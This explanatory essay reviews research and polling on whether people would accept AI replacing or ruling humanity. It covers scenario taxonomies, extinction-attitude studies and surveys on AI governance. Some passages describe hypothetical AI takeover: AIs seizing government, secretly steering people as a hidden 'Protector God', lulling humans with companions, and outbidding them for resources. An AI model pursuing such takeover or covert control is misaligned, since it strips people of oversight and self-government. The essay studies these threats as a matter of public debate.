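# Would people accept AI replacing humanity? The views of the public and of technologists

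## What would it mean for AI to replace humanity, and how is acceptance measured?

Replacement, or succession, is an outcome in which humans no longer exist and artificial intelligences carry on civilisation. The idea is older than today's AI companies. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted this outcome, and welcomed it, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Successionism is a disputed name for the view that such an outcome would be acceptable or even desirable. It is hard to say how many members of the public or technologists (the researchers, company staff, founders and investors behind AI) hold that view, because few surveys have asked directly and people who talk about AI "taking over" often have quite different futures in mind.

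### Five kinds of future

Most of the differences come down to whether humans are still around and who decides where society goes.

The philosopher Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes a simple form of replacement in which computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and the human population then dwindles to zero. This can happen without any killing, though in other versions the machines kill people.

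In a handover, humans survive but AI holds final control over the direction of society. The essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a future in which people live comfortably but no longer steer their civilisation. Handoverism, a word that came into use in 2026, is the view that humanity should eventually give control to a trustworthy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every intellectual task.

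"Final control" needs a clearer definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it comes in degrees and at different levels. A person can run a household, a business or a town even if humanity has lost its say over the larger course of events. The paper also summarises three forms of disempowerment from the work of Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in settling humanity's future. A handover requires only disenfranchisement, so its supporters can describe it as pleasant while its opponents, imagining the same world, describe it as a catastrophe.

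Coexistence means that humans and advanced AIs live side by side and neither replaces the other. For example, both might live in the same city, own property, trade and answer to the same courts. In a merger, humans become partly or wholly digital, for instance by linking their brains to computers or by "uploading", which is copying a mind into a machine. Some people have made plans for this. Torres recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 to have the company Nectome preserve their brains.

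Gradual disempowerment is a process that could lead to AI replacing humanity, rather than a particular outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and therefore their power as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to shape politics and culture in favour of more automation.

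Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people may even grow richer, living on dividends or a basic income, while almost all economic activity shifts to computing projects that no human understands or asked for. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many struggle to meet basic needs, and humanity could eventually go extinct. Both outcomes would come about without a sudden takeover or a vote. The argument depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds throughout these accounts.

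One kind of future can also turn into another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out a tree of probabilities: p₁ that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, and p₃ that its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humankind. In the most obvious path to doom, all three happen. A second path has probability p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄, where p₄ is the chance that a takeover by a well-aligned AI ends in doom anyway. Anyone who would accept rule by a benevolent AI is therefore also accepting the risk p₄.

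*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the same slide with a story. Two AI systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of people side with them, and their side wins a terrible war. The survivors lead entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to keep them calm. Later, once the economy no longer needs humans, the rulers break down the living world, including people, for raw materials, and the survivors are no longer in a position to notice it coming. The story is invented and is not evidence that a handover would go this way. But it shows why accepting a handover cannot be counted as accepting replacement, even though one might lead to the other.

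### Tegmark's map

The best-known list of these possibilities is in the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve "AI aftermath scenarios". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in about a sentence for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The right-hand column below sorts the scenarios by the outcomes just described, which are not Tegmark's categories.

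| Scenario | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants | AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit; people see the AIs as worthy heirs | Replacement |
| Conquerors | AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them | Replacement |
| Benevolent Dictator | AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules; most people think this a good thing | Handover |
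| Protector God | A nearly all-powerful AI promotes human happiness while hiding so well that many doubt it exists | Handover |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Handover, against human wishes |
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights | Coexistence, with some merger |
| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth | Coexistence under human control |
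| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income | Partial merger |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents any other from arising and interferes as little as it can | Mostly human control, with one AI veto |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research | No superintelligence |
| Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | No superintelligence |
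| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means first | Extinction with no successor |

The Descendants and Conquerors scenarios both end with a world of AIs and no people, but few people would feel the same about them. In Descendants, Conn's summary compares humans to parents proud of a child who outdoes them. In Conquerors, AIs kill humans by a method the humans don't understand. A survey question that mentions only "AI replacing humans" lets each respondent imagine either scenario, and the answers don't show which one they had in mind.

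The handover scenarios differ in what people know. In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, everyone knows that the AI is in charge, so the majority who approve understand what they are approving. In the Protector God scenario, the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own lives. They would also be content, but they would misunderstand their situation and be puzzled if asked whether they accept AI rule.

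Enslaved God is the hardest scenario to classify. Humans and a superintelligence exist side by side with humans in control, but the AI is a prisoner, and whether its products do good or harm depends on who controls it. Someone might reject this future for the AI's sake or out of distrust of its owners, without favoring replacement. Gradual disempowerment is not a separate scenario among the twelve, which all describe outcomes rather than the process leading to them.

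### Extinction with and without heirs

"Extinction" is similarly ambiguous, and writers usually clarify it with Torres's terms. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Tegmark's Self-destruction scenario is therefore both, while Descendants is only terminal. Even Conquerors is only terminal, because the AI that killed everyone would live on as humanity's successor. Torres adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. Examples would be an AI that turned the planet into paperclips and, for many philosophers, a civilisation of machines without consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience.

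Nearly everyone might tell a pollster that human extinction would be bad, but some might be picturing an empty planet and others thriving machine cities that they also dislike. Only the second group is judging replacement, and the pollster cannot tell the two apart. To learn what people think of replacement, a question has to state that humans are gone and that successors remain, and preferably describe the successors.

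Experts' answers are also hard to interpret, because experts define "humanity" differently. Torres (2025), *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives examples from philosophers. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our species and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every person alive without "humanity" going extinct. So two people can agree that the world should avoid human extinction even though one of them hopes to build the species that replaces ours. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, also finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means.

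Terms for extinction vary between sources. Torres in 2023 used "final extinction" for a case with no successors. A comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* calls this "terminal extinction" and says that most of that survey's questions assume it. Those questions therefore cannot show what philosophers think of an AI successor.

Torres applies the distinction to a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". According to Torres, many notable signatories object only to final and normative extinction. This may be true of some, but Torres infers it from the intellectual movements they belong to, and signatories did not have to say which kind of extinction they meant.

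### Expecting, fearing, tolerating, wanting

"Acceptance" is just as ambiguous. A person may think an outcome is likely, fear it, want it, or tolerate it because they see no way around it or because the alternatives look worse. Headlines about who "accepts" AI rule tend to conflate these attitudes, and the most serious confusion is between tolerating an outcome and wanting it.

Teslo reports a conversation that shows how these attitudes can differ within one person. An employee of a large AI company said of permanent rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI, "It's not my preferred outcome," but added that nobody can now prevent superintelligence and that once it exists, things can go no other way. The employee strongly expects handover and is fairly willing to tolerate it, but has little desire for it, and most fears a different outcome, that everyone might die. This is one anonymous remark in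 an essay by a critic of handover, so it cannot show how common the attitude is. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes it is widespread among those in charge, and that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan.

The public's fears about AI also don't translate directly into preferences about what to do. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national US poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what AI companies should do, only 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. This second question was about the pace of development, so the 30% figure doesn't show that most Americans are relaxed about extinction. Neither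 question let respondents say whether they would welcome an AI successor.

Tegmark complained that people ask "what will happen?" as if the future were settled, when they should ask what they want to happen. In its *superintelligence survey*, which grew out of the book, the Future of Life Institute therefore asked people what sort of future they wanted.

### Polls, vignettes and public statements

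Evidence on these questions comes in three main forms. The first is polling, which puts the same questions to many people and counts the answers. If the pollster draws respondents at random from a country's population, or carefully matches the sample to it, the percentages can represent the whole country, within a margin of error. An opt-in sample is riskier, because people who volunteer for a survey about superintelligence may be unusually keen on the subject or unusually frightened by it. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not easily for this enthusiasm or fear.

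Even with a good sample, a poll result applies only to the question asked. The firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Because the poll described AI going right, fear of a catastrophe is a less likely explanation for that answer than it would be in most AI polling. But the question was about handover, so applying the result to replacement would be an inference, and a poll alone seldom shows which part of a scenario people objected to.

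A vignette study can test which details of a scenario change people's judgement. Each participant reads a short invented scenario and rates it, and the researchers vary its details at random. Half might read that the AI successors can feel joy and pain, and the other half that they cannot, with every other word the same. Because participants are assigned at random, a gap between the two groups' average ratings is evidence that the detail changed people's judgement. But readers fill in what a short text leaves out. Someone who learns that the machines are conscious may also assume that they are kind, in which case the rating reflects both beliefs. A large gap also doesn't mean that many people approve, since a detail can raise the average rating from very bad to bad. And people who spend a minute on a paragraph may feel differently about the real thing, a problem that no method avoids.

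Collections of public statements are often the only direct evidence of what named individuals think, since they rarely answer questionnaires under their own names. These collections can establish what someone said and when, but it is harder to establish what they meant. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor suggests this, but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people. Torres also notes that many readers took the blogger Scott Alexander to be defending human disempowerment, whereas Torres takes him to favour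 extinction.

Even an outright denial doesn't always settle what someone believes. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea of handing control to AI, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued from Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' remarks that the company supports it anyway. The disavowal is on record, but the hidden belief is Williams's inference. Collections of statements are also selective, because people include the ones they find striking. A hundred alarming quotations would show that some technologists hold the view, but not whether one in three does or one in a thousand.

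## How bad do people think human extinction would be in itself?

Replacement by AI would be human extinction with a successor, so people's view of extinction alone is the baseline for judging their view of replacement. Two sets of psychological studies have measured how bad people think extinction would be. In every sample asked simply whether it would be bad, between 66% and 78% of people said yes. Their reasons are harder to find out but matter more here, because an AI successor might make up for some of the losses and not others.

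Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% chose bad. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "definitely bad", the average was 5.6. Participants felt even more strongly that humanity needs to prevent its extinction (6.0 out of 7). They tended to see a moral obligation to do so (5.7) and leaned towards funding prevention ahead of education, health care and social security (5.4).

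On average, they expected the future without extinction to be about as good as the present or slightly better (4.5, where 4 meant the same). The better a person expected that future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). People who believed more strongly that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence also tended to think extinction would be worse, but this link was weaker (0.22). These correlations don't show that hope for the future makes people judge extinction more harshly, but they suggest that many people were considering the lost future as well as the deaths.

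### The three-outcome test

The philosopher Derek Parfit found a way to separate those two concerns in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was the greater one, because only the last 1% takes humanity's whole future with it. He also predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert and colleagues were the first to test that prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because the word peace has pleasant associations, and they left the cause of the catastrophe open. They also lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Their participants compared these outcomes:

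- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put A first and C last then chose which gap in badness was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Those who chose the gap between B and C were classed as finding extinction uniquely bad.

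That is a demanding standard. If every death is equally bad, and the death of 1% of the world's population counts as one unit, the gap between A and B is 80 units. The gap between B and C is 20 units plus E, the extra badness a person sees in the end of humanity. The second gap is greater only if E exceeds 60 units, the equivalent of almost five billion deaths today. Someone who puts E lower than that may still think the end of humanity a terrible loss on top of the deaths.

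In the control condition, 23% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, a minority, as Parfit had predicted. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to one of four altered versions of the test, then repeated the experiment in the United States. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The full samples were 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

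| Version | What changed | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | People become unable to have children, and nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | If humanity survives, it enjoys a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

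The animal and sterilisation versions reduce the immediate harm. Most people feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying human, and sterilisation kills no one, but in both cases a species still ends. The salience version instead draws attention to the future. Participants were told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them. They could have worked this out for themselves, yet being told it doubled the British share. Schubert, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, concluded that lay views on the badness of extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about the question. People who did better on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Reflection may push people towards this view, though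 the studies did not test that.

Sterilisation is the version closest to a peaceful replacement, but its result is the only one that did not clearly repeat. Among Americans, the gap from the control condition was ten percentage points. If sterilisation had no real effect, chance would still produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The British result suggests that people give more weight to the lost future when nobody dies, but the American result leaves it unclear how much more. Neither result shows whether people think mass sterilisation is better or worse than mass death, because each participant saw only one version.

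The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants read that humanity was certain to recover from outcome B, that a surviving humanity would live in a world without war, crime or depression, and that in outcome C "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Schubert and colleagues attribute the rise from 50% to 77% to the quality of the promised future. Some of it may come from the line about knowledge and culture, which appears in no other version. That line might not hold if AIs outlived humans. In a 2018 talk, Schubert called the wording a very strong manipulation and said a milder one might persuade fewer people. He also suspected that pessimism explains much of the indifference in the control condition. In a preliminary study, people had expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, and he thought that belief would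 be easier to change than a deep conviction that extinction doesn't matter.

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, about 17% of the British control group. When they are included, only 19% of that group found extinction uniquely bad, and the figure for the utopia group falls from 77% to 67%. Some of those left out may have preferred an empty planet to a ruined one, or even to the present one. Schubert advised against reading much into such answers, since online samples always produce a few that are hard to understand. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation among the 196 Oxford students who took the control and utopia versions, because about a third of their control group gave an unexpected order. Among the students who gave the expected order, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version.

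Schubert and colleagues also gave the test to 71 people who named reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, as their most important cause. They were recruited through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the control version, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 35 of 37 (95%) in the utopia version, a difference that was not significant. Unlike the public, most of these people found extinction uniquely bad without being prompted to think about the future. They were volunteers from one movement, not a sample of AI researchers, but their answers suggest that the people most devoted to preventing extinction seem to care most about the future it would destroy. An AI successor might offer some kind of future, but the study did not ask whether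 they would accept that as a substitute.

### Good, bad or neither

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human extinction would be good, bad or neither. They included "neither" to separate people who are neutral about extinction from people who would welcome it. In July 2022, 69% of 185 Americans called extinction bad and 6.5% called it good. In February 2023, the shares among 143 people in China were 70% and 9.1%. In March 2024, they were 66% and 6.8% among another 251 Americans. The rest of each sample, between a fifth and just over a quarter, chose neither.

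About 12, 13 and 17 people in the three samples answered "good", so the apparent gap between China and the United States could easily be due to chance. The figures are only a rough guide, because all three samples were opt-in and the analysis excluded 59 of the 202 people recruited in China for failing an attention check.

Those who called extinction good do not necessarily support replacement either. A person who thinks the Earth would be better off without humans may also object to machines mining it. Answering "neither good nor bad" does not amount to consent. The 2024 participants also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), and 74% chose a number above the midpoint, although only 66% of the same people had called it bad. Some of those who first answered "neither" or "good" must have rated it above the midpoint minutes later.

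Coleman and colleagues gave the 2022 American sample a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad and asked participants to rate the strength of each. The reasons they endorsed most were that extinction would cause the loss of all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer pain. Only the last reason is about the people who die, which seems at odds with the three-outcome test, where most people gave the deaths more weight than the lost future. The list itself may partly explain the difference, since a listed reason, like the reminder in the salience version, can alert people to a consequence they might not have thought of. The task was also different, because participants could rate the loss of progress as a very strong reason without having to weigh it against billions of deaths.

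Most of the 2024 participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, but they were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Participants judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered the painless one bad, so pain was not their only objection. However, people who die painlessly in their sleep still lose the rest of their lives, so the finding doesn't show how much participants objected to early death and how much to humanity ending.

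People also give nothing up by calling extinction bad. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing it, compared with an estimated 2% now. But when the 2024 sample ranked extinction risk alongside seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

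Part of the reason is that people think other problems are more pressing. In 2022, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. But probability does not seem to fully explain how people rank extinction. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues had half the participants first consider a risk that could kill everyone in a city of a million. The median participant in that group would make human extinction the top priority at a probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group, yet both groups ranked extinction about equally against other issues. A 10 to 15 minute lesson on expected value (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) did not raise its priority either. How bad people think extinction would be is therefore a weak guide to what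 they would give up to prevent it, and the same may be true of how bad they think replacement would be.

### From extinction to replacement

Neither paper describes an AI successor in its main text, and most participants probably imagined a planet with nobody left on it. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, AI came far behind nuclear weapons and climate change. Any conclusion about replacement by AI is therefore an inference that depends on what a person minds about extinction.

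Someone who minds only the deaths should hardly be troubled by a painless replacement in which nobody dies early, but should find a violent one as bad as any other massacre, whatever the machines go on to achieve. This attitude looks common in the control condition, but it is probably less common than it appears there. Many who chose the gap between A and B may also see the end of humanity as a further, smaller loss, and the reasons people gave Coleman and colleagues went well beyond the deaths.

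For someone who minds the loss of human progress, how bad extinction would be depends largely on whether AIs would count as carrying that progress on. AIs could keep the libraries, finish the physics and go on writing music. One person might see this as human civilisation continuing, and another as AIs merely preserving what humans left behind. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, accept a limited version of the first view. They hold that humans have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should preserve humanity. But if climate change or an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink, they think it might be useful to envisage a successor that could preserve that value and hand it down. They offer this as a fallback for a species already facing extinction, and don't recommend that humanity step aside otherwise.

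Others may mainly regret the happy lives that nobody would get to live. In the experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola 2022), participants thought that creating new happy people was good, not merely neutral. If this extends to machines, people who believe that machines can be happy could think that a large, happy population of AIs would make up for the missing humans. But the experiments were about people, and they don't show that participants would have said the same of AIs.

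Some people may simply want humanity to last. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a humanity of 1 million at a time lasting 300,000 years to one of 1 billion at a time lasting 300 years. Both come to 300 billion years of human life, and the researchers held the total number of people and their happiness equal, so a wish for more happy lives cannot explain the choice. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has defended a similar idea. As Fanciullo describes it, Scheffler argues that people have reasons to keep the chain of human generations going that go beyond how good the future lives would be. Taken strictly, this would count against replacement by any AI, however cultured or contented, because the AI would not be part of that chain. Coleman and colleagues suspected that people prefer a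 longer-lasting humanity because they find personal meaning in knowing that it will continue for a long time, and planned a second study to test this. If they are right, an AI successor would satisfy only those who could find the same meaning in its survival.

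## Would the public accept AI ruling or replacing humans?

No representative poll appears to have asked people whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. Pollsters have asked about handing control to AI, and in the most direct of these polls, from November 2026, 59% of Americans rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Support is often higher when pollsters ask about AI taking power from politicians, and it reached 75% in China in a 2021 survey. Most other polls on advanced AI measure whether people fear it or oppose building it, and people can do either without having a view on AI replacing humanity.

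### A world run by superintelligence

Blue Rose Research, which ran the November poll on the futures that AI companies hope for, selected its sample of just over 2,000 people to be representative of American adults. Teslo gives these headline results, paraphrasing the questions:

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively |
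| A world without work | 65% oppose it |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

The 67% and 59% figures come from questions that sound the same. Chance rarely produces an eight-point gap in a poll of this size, so the wording or the answer options probably changed some people's responses. The 68% figure depends on the word "all". Someone who would let AI set interest rates and nothing else might not say that humans should make all major decisions, even though they are far from wanting AI to rule.

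The other 41% did not necessarily welcome a world run by superintelligence, since some of them will have been unsure. On the world without work, only 20% of respondents were in favour and 15% were unsure. If the 41% split in the same proportions, about 23% of Americans would welcome living under a superintelligence and 18% would be undecided. This is a guess based on answers to a different question.

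Two of the rows show that 59% reject a world run by superintelligence and 45% want no superintelligent agents at all, so at least 14% object to superintelligence running the world without asking for there to be no such agents. Some of them may hope for a superintelligence that takes orders.

The result on work is weaker evidence about handover than it looks, because it doesn't address who rules. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes an earlier Blue Rose survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Most respondents thought that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups most drawn to the idea, fewer than 30% saw a jobless world as freedom to pursue their own interests. Respondents also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, and the most popular view on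 ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots. Either humans or an AI could govern such a world, just as either could govern one in which everybody has a job.

The button result also needs careful interpretation. Two months before the Blue Rose poll, Quinnipiac University found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it, even though the stop it described would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting a poll from the same month, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Opinion may have hardened by November, but it seems more likely that many of the people who would push the button would have chosen to slow AI development if they had that option.

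### Taking power from politicians

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives a result that looks very different. In a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025, 41% supported a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, while 49% opposed it and 10% were not sure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 34% strongly against and 20% strongly in favour.

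Two further proposals went beyond policy. Of these young voters, 36% supported revising the Constitution so that an AI determines the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech, religious practice and property, and 35% supported putting an AI in control of all the world's largest militaries. An AI with all three powers would come close to final control over society. The published totals don't show how many voters supported all three proposals, so the share who endorsed something like a handover could be anywhere from zero to about a third.

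Rasmussen's questions gave people reasons to say yes. Before the first, it told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. Before the second, it told them that many are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. In the third, it mentioned the war in Ukraine and specified that the aim was to reduce deaths from war. All three questions began with "If AI continues to improve", and none mentioned anything that might go wrong. When The Washington Times (2025) reported the 41%, it quoted the question only from those words onwards, leaving out the statement about unhappiness with politicians.

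Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* says the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. The results also carry the name of the website StoppingSocialism.com. Such a group may benefit from alarming figures about young people's willingness to centralise power. But Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Socialism Research Center, offered a less alarming explanation when he told The Washington Times that young voters "overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them economically and politically". If Kendal is right, part of the 41% is a protest against the people now in office.

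Pollsters in other countries have also asked people to compare AI with politicians. Spain's IE University published *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* in 2019. In 2021, the university asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reported. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, asked them to compare AI with elected representatives. In the United States, the Pew Research Center asked whether AI should have any role in governing, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

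| Survey | Respondents | What AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Europeans | Make important decisions about running the country | One in four would prefer this |
| NBC Washington, on IE University's 2021 survey | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Take some seats in the national parliament | 51% of Europeans and 75% of people in China in favour; 60% of Americans opposed |
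| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 1,496 US likely voters under 40 | Control the majority of public policy decisions | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Axios, on Pew's 2025 survey | US adults | Play a role in decisions about how to govern | 60% oppose |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Decide better on the respondent's behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agree that it could |

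European support did not necessarily double between 2019 and 2021, because the questions were so different. The 2021 proposal would have left parliament mostly human, with a few AI members, and it also meant fewer politicians, which plenty of voters want for its own sake. IE University nevertheless announced the result under a headline saying that one in two Europeans want to replace their MPs "with robots". The gap between China and the United States is harder to dismiss, since people in both countries were considering the same proposal, although giving up an elected representative means something different in each country.

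Answers to questions like these reflect people's views of politicians as much as their views of AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but trust in representatives is low in many countries. The Project does not interpret this result as a wish to be ruled by AI, and reports that participants strongly favoured AI that helps them understand issues and make their own informed choices.

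People answer differently when the alternative to AI is an ordinary human in an everyday role. According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of Europeans would rather have a human boss than a flawless AI. A flawless AI ought to remove any worry about mistakes, so some people seem to mind having a machine over them however well it performs. That objection would also apply to a benevolent superintelligence.

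Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about the use of AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these cases. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not have AI used at all, while 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. Coauthor Katherine Ognyanova said people will tolerate AI having some part in such decisions as long as it doesn't make the final one.

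Several things could explain the large gap between fewer than 10% here and 41% in the Rasmussen poll. The Rutgers sample included older adults, and it was an opt-in sample that the researchers weighted to match the population. Respondents could choose a middle option, AI that assists, which the young voters did not have. They were also judging AI in today's institutions, and a person who would not trust a chatbot with a parole hearing might still trust a superintelligence with one. The Rutgers figures are good evidence that Americans don't want to hand over such decisions now, but they can't show whether people would always object.

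The clearest endorsement of human control may come from an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. Support was about as high for protecting workers, and it crossed party lines. But the same uncertainty about timing applies here. A handoverist, who wants to hand over control *eventually*, could give the same answer because they may be as anxious as anyone to keep control of current systems.

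### How close polls have come to replacement

The closest thing to a direct survey question dates from 2017, when the Future of Life Institute put a survey online alongside Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. By the time the Institute posted the answers, 14,866 people had taken it. Among other things, respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrives, and what a future civilisation should strive for. They also chose their preferred future from Tegmark's twelve scenarios. One of these was Descendants, in which AIs are humanity's worthy heirs, so anyone who chose it was choosing a gentle version of replacement.

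The Institute presented the breakdown in charts and gave no figure for Descendants in the text. Even an exact percentage would be weak evidence of public opinion, because the respondents volunteered for a survey tied to a book about superintelligence. Asking people for their favourite scenario also doesn't show which ones they would accept. Someone who most wants the Egalitarian Utopia may still find Descendants acceptable, and people who pick Descendants may do so only because they think the other eleven are worse. A survey of acceptance would have to ask about each scenario separately.

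The Future of Life Institute's next large survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that respondents named "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. "Replacement" here meant the replacement of human decision-making, not of humans, so it is closer to handover.

The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated how good a reason each of six risks was for not developing it:

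| Risk | All adults | High AI knowledge | Low AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
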